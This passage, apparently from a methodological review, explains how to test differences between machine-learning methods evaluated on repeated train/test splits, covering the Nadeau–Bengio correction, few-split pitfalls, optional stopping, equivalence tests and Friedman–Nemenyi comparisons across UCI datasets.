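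With 20 splits at 90/10, the correction replaces 1/20 = 0.050 with 1/20 + 1/9 = 0.161. The standard error grows by a factor of √(0.161/0.050), or about 1.8, and t shrinks by the same factor. An uncorrected t must therefore reach about 3.8, instead of 2.1, to be significant after the correction.

| Splits at 90/10 | Correction divides t by | Smallest significant mean difference, plain test | Smallest significant mean difference, corrected test |
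|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.24 s_d | 1.55 s_d |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.72 s_d | 1.04 s_d |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.47 s_d | 0.84 s_d |
| 100 | 3.48 | 0.20 s_d | 0.69 s_d |
| Unlimited | no limit | 0 | 0.65 s_d |

As K grows, 1/K vanishes and the corrected t for 90/10 splits approaches d̄ / (s_d √(1/9)) = 3·d̄/s_d. More splits of the same data will therefore not make a mean difference significant if it is below about 0.65 s_d. At 80/20, n_te/n_tr is 1/4 and the limit is 2·d̄/s_d, so the mean difference has to exceed 0.98 s_d. But the larger test sets at 80/20 also reduce s_d, so these splits are not worse. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, s_d is a third smaller than at 90/10, which exactly offsets the higher threshold.

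The invented example with five splits remains significant after the correction at 90/10, with t falling from −4.47 to −3.58 and p rising from 0.011 to about 0.023. The gap of 0.14 between two neural linear models on Boston housing does not remain significant. If the table rests on 20 splits and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.98, the correction raises p from 0.03 to 0.19. Even with a perfect correlation, the standard error would be 0.23 − 0.19 = 0.04, which gives a plain t of 3.5 and a corrected t of 1.95, still below the significance threshold. On protein, a neural linear model outperformed the plain network by 0.45. If those results come from five splits, t is at least 20 before the correction and at least 16 after it.

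*Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 50 differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, with a mean difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The uncorrected test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* reports uncorrected p-values beside the corrected ones for transparency. The uncorrected values range from about 10⁻¹¹ down to 10⁻⁵⁶, and the paper warns readers not to treat them as evidence.

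### How the correction performed in simulations

Nadeau and Bengio tested their approximation on three kinds of problem. They drew 1,000 datasets for each setting, enough to measure the true correlation between splits. In the regression problem, they compared always predicting the training mean with fitting a straight line, on 200 or 2,000 cases. The other two were classification problems, one with two simulated classes and one with 300-case samples of the letter recognition data. The table gives the range of their 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the two methods. In the middle column, they used half the cases for training and a tenth for testing, and left the rest unused.

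| Problem | 90% training, 10% test (assumed ρ = 0.10) | 50% training, 10% test (assumed ρ = 0.17) | 50% training, 50% test (assumed ρ = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: training mean against a straight line | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Two simulated classes: tree against linear regression | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Letters: tree against nearest neighbour | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.21 |

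At 90/10, the guess of 0.10 is about right or somewhat too high. At 50/50, the guess of 0.50 is far too high in the classification problems. If the true correlation is 0.15, the corrected standard error for 15 50/50 splits is about twice what it should be. The correction therefore suits the usual UCI protocol much better than designs with large test sets.

The Type I errors followed the same pattern. At a nominal level of 10%, the plain test's error rate was far too high in every case, and it rose with the number of splits. Nadeau and Bengio described the corrected test at 90/10 as usually accurate or slightly conservative. It was markedly more powerful than the 5×2 test when both had a similar Type I error. They advised using at least 10 splits, because 5 gave too little power, and saw little benefit beyond 15.

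Two exceptions matter for regression benchmarks. In two of the four regression settings, the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis too often when half the cases were used for training and a tenth for testing, although the assumed correlation was about right. The cause was skewness in the average difference, which a larger standard error does not remove. The correction was also too small for a decision tree's own error rate, as opposed to the difference between its error rate and another method's. With 200 simulated cases split 90/10, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.19 instead of the assumed 0.10, as expected for an algorithm that is sensitive to its training data.

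Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a method that avoids guessing ρ. It cuts the dataset into two halves and runs the full set of splits separately within each. Because the halves share no cases, half the squared difference between their averages is an unbiased estimate of the variance, though for smaller training sets. Results are probably more variable with less training data, so this should overestimate the variance for the full dataset. A single cut gives a very noisy estimate, so they repeated the procedure with ten random cuts. At 90/10, the test was conservative, as intended. With 15 splits, it requires 315 runs of each method, compared with 15 for the corrected t-test, which may explain why the corrected t-test became standard.

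### Whether the verdict survives new splits

Two laboratories can apply the same test to the same dataset and reach different conclusions because they drew different random splits. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argued that researchers should judge a test by its replicability as well as by its Type I error and power. They call replicability low if the test's outcome depends strongly on the particular random split. After comparing popular tests on standard algorithms and benchmark datasets, they recommended the corrected t-test applied to repeated k-fold cross-validation.

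Using more splits makes the test result more stable, even where the extra splits add little information about expected risk. If the average difference over all possible 90/10 splits of a dataset is 0.84 s_d, exactly the threshold for 20 splits, each laboratory that draws 20 splits has about an even chance of a significant result, and two laboratories agree only about half the time. With 100 splits, about 93% of laboratories would find a significant difference, and two of them would agree about 87% of the time. The 5×2 test is less stable because its numerator is a single difference. In the invented example, relabelling two halves of the data changed the result.

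A test can be replicable and still give the wrong answer. With enough splits of one data file, the plain t-test is also replicable, even when it falsely detects a difference in expected risk, because every laboratory uses the same cases.

### Is the correction too conservative?

*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applied the corrected test to 100 splits of each of four small regression datasets and described the correction as "known to be conservative". The correction is conservative only when n_te/(n_te + n_tr) is larger than the true correlation, ρ. Researchers may well call it conservative whenever a steady lead over 100 splits becomes non-significant, but part of that effect is warranted. If ρ is above zero, the variance of the mean difference has a floor that more splits cannot lower, and a test that ignored this floor would overstate the evidence in the dataset.

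The correlation is sometimes lower than the corrected test assumes. In one of Nadeau and Bengio's classification settings, it was between 0.05 and 0.065 at 90/10. If it is 0.055, the corrected test with 20 splits has a Type I error of about 2% instead of 5%, and so misses some differences that an accurate test would detect. Dietterich's simulation is more extreme, because whether an algorithm misclassifies a case is largely random in each split, so reusing the case creates little correlation. When the error rate is 10%, the corrected standard error would be about three times too large, and the test would almost never reject.

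Some real algorithms behave a little like this simulation. Eve and colleagues measured how much repeated splitting reduces evaluation noise. They expressed this gain as how many times larger a single test set would need to be to have the same effect. With 80/20 splits, Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies that the gain cannot exceed five. After 200 splits in simulated regression, it was close to that limit for ridge regression (4.8) and extra trees (4.9). But it was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for random features, whose errors on a given case change more between runs. This suggests that the correction is too severe for neural networks, which many UCI papers study. The evidence is indirect, because the gains describe the scores of single algorithms, not paired differences, and leave out variation in the predictors' true errors. When Eve and colleagues tested differences within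 one dataset, they often missed real ones, and adding splits did not help.

The approximation can also err in the other direction. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) analyses tests of whether a treatment works better for some people than for others. These tests also train on some folds and evaluate on another. With a single input variable, the correction is conservative with few folds but too lenient with many. The statistic in that setting may also not be close to normal, in which case no adjustment of the variance is enough.

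*Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects, replaces the fixed guess with an estimate of ρ for each dataset and each pair of methods. It first estimates s_test, the share of the variance in the paired difference that comes from the choice of test cases. To do this, it keeps the trained predictors fixed, resamples their test sets 200 times and compares the resulting variance with the variance over all 30 trials. It then computes

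ρ = o_test × s_test + o_train × (1 − s_test),

where o_test and o_train are the proportions of test and training cases that two trials have in common. On simulated data, where every trial draws a fresh sample, ρ is zero and the plain t-test is correct.

For 90/10 splits, o_test is 0.1 and o_train is 0.9. If the choice of test cases accounts for 90% of the variance, the formula gives ρ = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, nearly twice Nadeau and Bengio's value. This estimate is deliberately cautious because it treats all the remaining variance, including the part that comes from random initial weights, as shared between trials in proportion to the training overlap. Nadeau and Bengio's measured correlations for paired differences at 90/10 were all below 0.12. Even if ρ were 0.18, the corrected test with 20 splits would have a Type I error of about 12%, compared with 38% for the plain test. So at 90/10, the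 correction can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the corrected test's Type I error will still be much closer to the nominal 5% than the plain test's.

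## Testing with few splits

Some experiments have far fewer than 20 splits. The standard UCI protocol uses only five for the protein data, and researchers who train large networks often stop after three runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposes a way to judge small improvements from about three paired runs, points out that the usual tests are designed for many datasets or folds, while deep learning papers often have one dataset and a few seeds. A t-test can be computed from as few as two differences, but a small K changes what both significant and non-significant results mean.

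### How large the difference has to be

Whether a result is significant depends on the ratio of the mean difference d̄ to the standard deviation s_d. The table gives the smallest ratio that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

| Splits | Size of t needed | Plain test | Corrected test, 90/10 | Corrected test, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 2.87 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
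| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.15 |

For the two neural linear models on Boston housing whose mean RMSEs differ by 0.14, the standard deviation of the paired differences, s_d, is about 0.34 if their errors have a correlation of 0.95. With five splits, the mean difference would have to reach 0.43 to be significant in the plain test and 0.53 in the corrected one. Nine of the ten models in that comparison have mean RMSEs within 0.34 of one another, so five splits could hardly separate any of them.

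With five splits, the threshold is 1.86 s_d at 80/20 and 1.55 s_d at 90/10. However, under the approximation behind the correction, s_d is a third smaller at 80/20, so the 80/20 threshold is equivalent to 1.24 s_d on the 90/10 scale. Larger test sets therefore help detect smaller differences when splits are few, but they leave less data for training. Fava describes this as a trade-off between statistical power and modelling power.

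*Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Aligned Multimodal Neuroimaging Classification* reports paired t-tests on five cross-validation folds and calls them exploratory because the sample is small and the training sets overlap. It also reports Cohen's d (a difference divided by a standard deviation) values of 0.72, 0.85, 1.45 and 1.98. If that standard deviation is s_d, the two largest values pass the uncorrected threshold of 1.24, but only the largest passes the corrected threshold of 1.86 for folds that each hold a fifth of the data.

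### What five differences can tell

With few splits, s_d is a poor estimate of the true standard deviation over splits. If the differences are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times s_d with three splits, from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20. The t distribution allows for this, so the plain test still has the right rate of false alarms when the differences are independent. But the standard error may be badly wrong in any one experiment. With five splits, s_d is less than half the true standard deviation in about one experiment in eleven, which makes a modest mean difference look very consistent.

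Significant results also exaggerate the difference. Suppose that the mean difference over all splits of a dataset is half the standard deviation over splits. For a claim about that dataset alone, the splits are independent, and the plain test with five splits detects the difference only 14% of the time. Such an experiment is significant only if d̄ is unusually large, s_d is unusually small, or both. The mean difference in significant experiments is therefore about twice the true one, on average. With 20 splits, 56% of experiments are significant, and they exaggerate the difference by a factor of about 1.3. The corrected test at 90/10 with five splits detects the same difference 8% of the time, and the exaggeration is slightly greater than with the plain test because results must be more extreme to be significant.

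The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does not assume normality, but with five pairs a two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that one method wins all five splits is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which is the smallest possible p-value. Significance requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all must favour the same method. The t-test can give a much smaller p-value from five pairs only because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and five values are too few to check that assumption.

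Bootstrapping is also unreliable with only three differences. In the simplest version, a researcher draws three values with replacement from the three observed differences, takes their mean, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. All three draws are the smallest difference with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the interval starts at the smallest difference and, by the same argument, ends at the largest. It therefore excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time when the two methods are equally good.

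Few splits also leave much of the data untested. After five 90/10 splits of the Boston data, about 300 of the 506 cases have never been in a test set. With 80/20 splits, a third of the cases would still be untested. If a handful of very hard cases determines which method has the lower RMSE, five splits may well miss most of them.

### A published comparison with five splits

Goulet Coulombe published enough detail for a reader to redo the test. His modified network replaces the attention layer of the FT-Transformer, a network for tabular data, with an explicit regression on products and squares of the inputs. He ran both networks on five random 80/20 splits of eight datasets and reported the mean paired difference in R² with its standard error. R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, so positive differences favour the modified network.

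With five 80/20 splits, the correction replaces 1/5 with 1/5 + 1/4. The standard error grows by a factor of √(0.45/0.20) = 1.5, and t shrinks by the same factor.

| Dataset | Mean difference in R² | Plain t | Plain p | Corrected t | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | +0.0020 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Yacht | +0.0013 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Energy | +0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
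| Concrete | +0.0091 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Airfoil | +0.0030 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Abalone | +0.0054 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Kin8nm | +0.0057 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| Protein | +0.0289 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.09 |

The plain test finds two significant differences, on Kin8nm and protein, and the corrected test finds none. The ratio d̄/s_d is about 1.5 for both datasets, which lies between the plain threshold of 1.24 and the corrected one of 1.86. (Eight datasets also give eight chances of a false alarm, which calls for a further correction.)

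The correction may be too severe here. Goulet Coulombe capped the larger datasets, including Kin8nm (8,192 cases) and protein (45,730), at 5,000 cases. The correction applies as it stands if every split used the same 5,000, but if each split drew its own, two splits of the protein data would share only about a ninth of their cases, and the plain p-value would be closer to the truth.

He also repeated the comparison without the cap. On Kin8nm the new network stayed ahead, with an R² of 0.931 against 0.924. On protein, with 36,584 training cases instead of 4,000, the FT-Transformer led by 0.617 to 0.613. The new network's earlier lead on protein may still have been real, since the better method can change with the training size. But that lead, the most impressive margin in the table, is little evidence of how the methods compare on the full protein dataset.

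Goulet Coulombe puts little weight on the individual tests. He describes six of the eight margins as within seed noise and bases his case instead on the new network being ahead on all eight datasets. He reran both networks for his ablation study, and their scores were within 0.002 of the first runs on every dataset. The new network's leads on California housing, yacht and energy are no larger than 0.002.

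### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Five splits provide very little evidence about the difference between the two networks on the yacht dataset, so p = 0.85 does not show that they perform equally well. The corrected 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.025 to +0.028. The FT-Transformer leaves only 0.012 of the variance unexplained, so the data are compatible with the new network either removing all the remaining error or tripling it.

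A claim of equality requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher first chooses a margin m below which a difference is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction, and the researcher rejects it if a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. For the yacht dataset, the corrected 90% interval runs from −0.019 to +0.022. With these five splits, a researcher could therefore establish equivalence only for a margin above 0.022, which is nearly twice the variance that the FT-Transformer leaves unexplained.

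*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies this idea to repeated training runs. It says that each run must repeat every random stage that the compared methods would go through. If all the runs start from one pretrained network, the result applies only to that network. One check uses two groups of 12 runs drawn from a pool of 25 for the same language model. The paper cautions that even with 25 runs, uncertainty about the underlying distribution of scores may outweigh the other errors.

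### Adding splits until the result is significant

Running more splits because the first five gave p = 0.09 raises the false alarm rate. If the true mean difference is zero and the differences are independent, a plain t-test after 20 splits, with the number fixed in advance, gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the researcher instead tests after 5, 10, 15 and 20 splits and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 13%. With no limit on the number of splits, a significant result is certain eventually. On a real dataset the plain test reaches significance sooner, because the mean difference over all splits of one dataset is almost never exactly zero.

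Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how the number of repetitions alone affects the false positive rate. They made two copies of each dataset and independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies, so neither had an expected advantage. Across 420 scenarios, the plain paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test had false positive rates of about 19% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation. The rate was 77% after 30 rounds and kept rising towards 100% with further rounds. They also examined 210 biomedical studies from high-impact journals that compared models with tests on cross-validation results, and found that 204 used tests that assume independence.

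Researchers can manipulate a test's result by choosing the numbers of folds and repetitions, even if they don't stop early. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, trained a logistic regression on brain data, then made two classifiers by adding a random vector to its coefficients and subtracting the same vector from them. On one of their three datasets, going from one repetition of cross-validation to ten raised the share of plain t-tests that were significant by 0.49 on average. The corrected test gave larger p-values, but whether they were significant still depended on the numbers of folds and repetitions. Some of the significant results may reflect real differences, because any particular random vector probably leaves one classifier slightly better than the other, and more repetitions make that easier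 to detect.

In a second experiment, Jafrasteh and colleagues compared five ordinary classifiers in pairs, using 25 cross-validation set-ups and four tests, which gave 100 results for each pair. On their largest dataset, every pair differed significantly under at least one combination of set-up and test, but no pair did under all 100. A researcher who could choose the combination could therefore have reported almost any of these pairs as different or not different.

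The remedy is to fix the number of splits before looking at the results and to report it. Zeng and colleagues also ask authors to state which values enter the test. Five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times can produce 500 separate differences or 100 averages, which give different p-values. Running extra splits later does no harm as long as the decision to run them does not depend on the p-value.

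### What extra splits add to the estimate

More splits make the average more precise. Eve and colleagues measure this effect with the sample gain, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to match the precision of the average over K splits. If 20 splits of the Boston data have a gain of 4, their average is as precise as the score from one split with 204 test cases instead of 51. Precision here refers only to evaluation noise.

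Let ρ_δ be the correlation between the evaluation errors of two splits, meaning the amounts by which the test scores miss the true errors of their predictors. If evaluation noise falls in inverse proportion to the size of the test set, the gain is approximately

G_K = K / (1 + (K−1)ρ_δ).

K splits would be worth K separate test sets if their results were uncorrelated, but a positive correlation ρ_δ limits the gain to 1/ρ_δ. The next table gives the gains in simulated regression, with 1,000 training cases, 80/20 splits and 1,000 datasets.

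| Algorithm | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extra trees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The gains for all four methods were still rising after five splits. A common rule is to stop there when each test set holds a fifth of the data, because five folds test every case once. With more splits, ridge regression and extra trees leveled off at a gain of about 5, while the neural network and random features, whose errors change more between runs, continued to gain. With 100 training cases, closer to the size of the small UCI datasets, the gains after 20 splits ranged from 4.0 to 10.5. Three image classifiers trained on 400 scans of lymph tissue reached gains of 7.6 to 11.1 after 20 splits, but these figures are rough because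 they come from only 50 repetitions.

The gain itself is measurable only with a very large set of extra cases, which a researcher with a small dataset lacks. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a substitute, the redundancy, which needs only the first few splits:

1. For each pair of splits, find the cases that both of them held out.
2. Compute the correlation, over those cases, between the losses of the two predictors (for example, their squared errors).
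3. Average this correlation over all pairs and multiply it by the share of the data in each test set.

The result replaces ρ_δ in the formula. With an 80/20 split, a correlation of 0.9 between the losses gives a redundancy of 0.18 and a predicted gain of 4.5 after 20 splits, while a correlation of 0.3 gives a redundancy of 0.06 and a predicted gain of 9.3. The substitution does not account for the fact that a case tested in one split may have been used to train the predictor in another.

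In 12,150 simulated runs with a design fixed in advance, no run in the highest third of redundancy after three splits came from a configuration with a gain of 10 or more at 20 splits. Of the runs in the lowest third, 34% came from configurations with a gain of at least 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, but low redundancy only makes it worthwhile to continue. Stopping based on redundancy is also much safer than stopping based on a p-value, because one algorithm's redundancy does not depend on which method is ahead. Redundancy will be noisy on very small datasets such as the yacht data, where two 90/10 splits share only about three test cases.

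Extra splits also help with ranking. In another simulation, Eve and colleagues compared versions of extra trees with 2, 20 and 200 trees, where more trees are always better. Averaging over 10 splits ranked the three correctly 95% of the time with about a tenth as much data as a single split needed.

### Why the corrected test still misses real differences

Finding the right order is easier than confirming it with a significance test. Eve and colleagues checked this on the tissue scans in 15 comparisons, using three networks (DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101) and five training sizes. They established the true order by scoring many trained networks on about 245,000 further images, and found a significant difference in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Then they applied the corrected t-test to up to 20 splits of a single small dataset, as an ordinary researcher would, and repeated this on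 50 datasets for each comparison.

In nine of the 14 comparisons, the test with 20 splits never detected the difference. The table shows six of the 14, with the better network first.

| Comparison | Training images | True lead in accuracy | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant and right, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 80 | 0.067 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
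| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.009 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 240 | 0.034 | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 400 | 0.036 | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 640 | 0.040 | 76% | 100% | 32% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 640 | 0.040 | 74% | 100% | 26% |

More splits did not increase the power much. Where it rose at all, it rose until about five or ten splits and then fluctuated, because Nadeau and Bengio's correction includes the term n_te/n_tr. At 80/20, this term keeps the standard error above half of s_d regardless of the number of splits. With 20 splits, the mean difference has to exceed 1.15 s_d to be significant. If the differences are normally distributed, a network with that lead wins about 87% of single splits, but none of the 14 better networks won more than 78%.

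Part of this caution is probably excessive. If the average over 20 splits had the right sign on 98% of datasets, the true difference would be about two true standard errors from zero, and a test using the true standard error would detect it about half the time. In the comparison of MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101 with 240 training images, the average had the right sign on all 50 datasets, but the corrected test detected no difference on any of them. The correction assumes a correlation of 0.2 for 80/20 splits, while the redundancy of such networks, measured on accuracy, was between 0.03 and 0.10. Redundancy describes the scores of one network, not paired differences, but these low values also suggest that the assumed correlation is too high.

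That does not make it safe to shrink the correction. To check for false alarms, Eve and colleagues compared each network's results on some splits of a dataset with its results on other splits of the same dataset. The test gave a significant difference in at most 8% of runs with two splits and at most 6% with three to ten, which is consistent with the nominal 5%. But this check is easier to pass than a real comparison, because a network cannot have an advantage over itself on any dataset. The differences are therefore independent, and with ten splits the corrected test should give a false alarm only about 0.2% of the time.

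The two shuffled copies in the simulations by Zeng and colleagues are a harder check, because a particular sample can favour one copy over the other. The corrected test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. The rate stayed under control with a second way of simulating equal models. With a smaller correction, the test would have found more of the real differences between the tissue classifiers, but it would also have given more false positives in the scenarios where the current correction is already too small.

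The size of the dataset limits a test's power, and no correction can remove that limit without further assumptions. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) proves an upper bound on the power of any test that treats the algorithm as a black box and assumes nothing about the data. In some settings, a simple test comes close to this bound. It splits the data into separate batches, trains the algorithm on all but one case in each batch, and tests it on the remaining case. For a claim about training on 277 cases, the 308 yacht cases provide only one batch, and so one test result. If the question were whether a classifier beats guessing between two classes, one batch would give this test at most 10% power at the 5% level, even if the classifier never made a mistake. Getting more power from 308 cases requires assumptions, such as the correlation built into the corrected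 test.

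## Comparing methods over several datasets

A typical UCI table has about ten datasets as rows and several methods as columns, and the authors want to conclude that their method is better overall. They can run a paired test on each row and count the significant results, or they can treat each dataset as a single observation and run one test across the rows. Some papers combine the two by pooling the results of every split of every dataset in one test, which repeats the problem of reused data on a larger scale.

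### Ten tests in one table

Suppose two methods are equally good on all ten datasets and each test has a Type I error rate of exactly 5%. The probability that all ten tests are non-significant is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the table has a 40% chance of containing at least one false positive. That chance rises as more methods are compared. Ober and Rasmussen's ten models form 45 pairs, and testing every pair on nine datasets would take 405 tests per measure. If all the models were equally good, about 20 of those tests would be significant by chance.

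The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs p < 0.005, which keeps the probability of any false positive in the table at or below 5%. Williams notes that this holds even if the tests are not independent. The correction also reduces power. With 20 splits at 90/10, the corrected t-test requires a mean difference of 0.84 s_d at the 0.05 level and 1.27 s_d at the 0.005 level. In the comparison of two networks on eight datasets with five splits each, the two smallest uncorrected p-values were both 0.03. The Bonferroni threshold for eight tests is 0.006, so neither would be significant even under the plain t-test.

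Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and loses less power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares three tuned versions of the decision tree program C4.5 with the untuned one and reports p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Only the first difference is significant under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.017, while the first two are significant under Holm's thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

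Neither correction works if the individual p-values are wrong. If the differences from two splits have a correlation of 0.1, the plain t-test with 20 splits has a Type I error rate of 26%. A table of ten datasets would then contain 2.6 false positives on average, and at least one with 95% probability. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces the error rate to about 9% per dataset, but the chance of at least one false positive in the table is still 62%.

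These errors carry over into counts such as "six significant wins, three ties, one loss". Demšar surveyed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 and found that between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers each year reported such counts. The counts were meant to leave out wins that might be due to chance, but a threshold of 0.05 does not separate chance wins from real ones. The threshold also discards evidence. If A beats B on each of 1,000 datasets without a single significant result, the count is 1,000 ties, although equally good methods would almost never produce such a run.

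### One score per method and dataset

Demšar instead proposes reducing each dataset to one score per method, such as the average error over 20 splits, and testing whether the differences between methods are consistent across datasets. The sample size is then the number of datasets, N, regardless of how many splits or rows each one has.

This avoids the problem of overlapping splits. Suppose that the errors are in comparable units, that the true difference between two methods varies from task to task with variance τ², and that the measured difference on one dataset misses the true one by an amount with variance v. If the datasets are independent, the average of the N measured differences has variance

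(τ² + v)/N.

Running more splits reduces only the part of v that comes from the choice of splits. The researcher does not have to separate the parts of v or guess a correlation, because the spread of the N measured differences already reflects both τ² and v. The analysis does not use the spread within a dataset, which is misleading. Twenty splits give a more precise score than one, but each dataset still counts as one observation.

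Demšar recommends comparing two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to datasets instead of splits. In an example with 14 datasets, the rank sums were 93 for C4.5 with one setting tuned and 12 for the untuned version. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21.

RMSE adds a difficulty because its units differ between datasets. Errors are around 3 on Boston housing but below 0.01 on the naval data, so the naval result would barely affect an average over datasets. The Wilcoxon test has a milder form of this problem, since it ranks the differences by size and would nearly always give the naval difference the lowest rank. Dividing each difference by the average of the two methods' errors, which Demšar suggests for the t-test, puts the datasets on a common scale. The sign test and the Friedman test do not need a common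 scale, because the sign test only counts wins and the Friedman test ranks the methods within each dataset.

### A Friedman test on published scores

The Friedman test compares three or more methods at once. It ranks them on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks over the datasets. The next table applies the test to the mean test log likelihoods of three two-layer models from Ober and Rasmussen. The first is the plain network. The second trains that network and then fits a Bayesian linear regression to its learned features. The third trains the features and the regression together, and is the neural linear model that had the lowest RMSE on Boston housing. Ranks are in brackets, and tied methods each get the average of their ranks.

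| Dataset | Plain network | Regression added afterwards | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.85 (3) | −2.71 (2) | −2.58 (1) |
| Concrete | −3.20 (2.5) | −3.20 (2.5) | −3.08 (1) |
| Energy | −0.82 (3) | −0.71 (2) | −0.54 (1) |
| Kin8nm | 1.20 (3) | 1.24 (2) | 1.25 (1) |
| Naval propulsion | 5.70 (3) | 6.65 (2) | 7.96 (1) |
| Power plant | −2.80 (3) | −2.78 (2) | −2.73 (1) |
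| Protein | −2.89 (3) | −2.86 (2) | −2.78 (1) |
| Red wine | −0.97 (1) | −0.98 (2.5) | −0.98 (2.5) |
| Yacht | −2.03 (3) | −1.75 (2) | −0.99 (1) |
| Average rank | 2.72 | 2.11 | 1.17 |

If the three models were equally good, each average rank R_j would be close to 2. With M methods and N datasets, the Friedman statistic measures how far the averages depart from this:

χ² = [12N / (M(M+1))] × [ΣR_j² − M(M+1)²/4].

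Here it is 9 × (13.23 − 12) = 11.1. Demšar prefers a less conservative version,

F = (N−1)χ² / (N(M−1) − χ²),

with M−1 and (M−1)(N−1) degrees of freedom. Its value is 12.7, which gives p = 0.0005, so the three models are not all equally good.

A follow-up test is needed to find out which ones differ. The Nemenyi test calls two methods different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

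CD = q √(M(M+1)/(6N)),

where q grows with the number of methods to allow for the number of pairs. For three methods q is 2.343, and the critical difference is 1.10. The gap between the plain network and the model trained together is 1.56, which is significant. The other two gaps, 0.94 and 0.61, are not.

### Ranking every split

In *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation*, Bui, Li and colleagues (2016) used this procedure to compare deep Gaussian processes, which stack several layers of a flexible probabilistic model, with Bayesian neural networks on the ten standard UCI datasets. Their one change was to rank the methods on every split of every dataset and average all those ranks. They drew the critical difference on the resulting diagram. Ober and Rasmussen did the same with their ten models on nine datasets.

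Nine datasets with 20 splits each would give 180 sets of ranks, but the standard protocol uses only five splits for protein, which reduces the number to 165. The critical difference shrinks as the number of sets, N, grows. For ten methods, q is 3.164, and the critical difference is 4.52 with nine observations, one per dataset, but only 1.05 with 165.

The Friedman test assumes that the sets of ranks are independent. Ranks from splits of the same dataset are not independent, because a dataset that suits method A will put A ahead on most of its splits. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, but A wins 75% of splits on half of all datasets and B wins 75% on the other half. A researcher draws nine datasets, runs 20 splits of each and compares the methods' ranks over all 180 splits. With two methods, this means counting wins, and 104 wins out of 180 are enough for significance. If six of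 the nine datasets favour A, it will win 105 splits on average. The test gives a false positive about 41% of the time. If the researcher instead counts one winner per dataset, significance requires eight wins out of nine, and the false positive rate is 4%.

Demšar, whom both studies cite for the method, warns against this step. Versions of the Friedman test exist for several observations per method and dataset, but they require independent observations, and results from overlapping training sets are not independent. Demšar knew of no test that accounts for the overlap.

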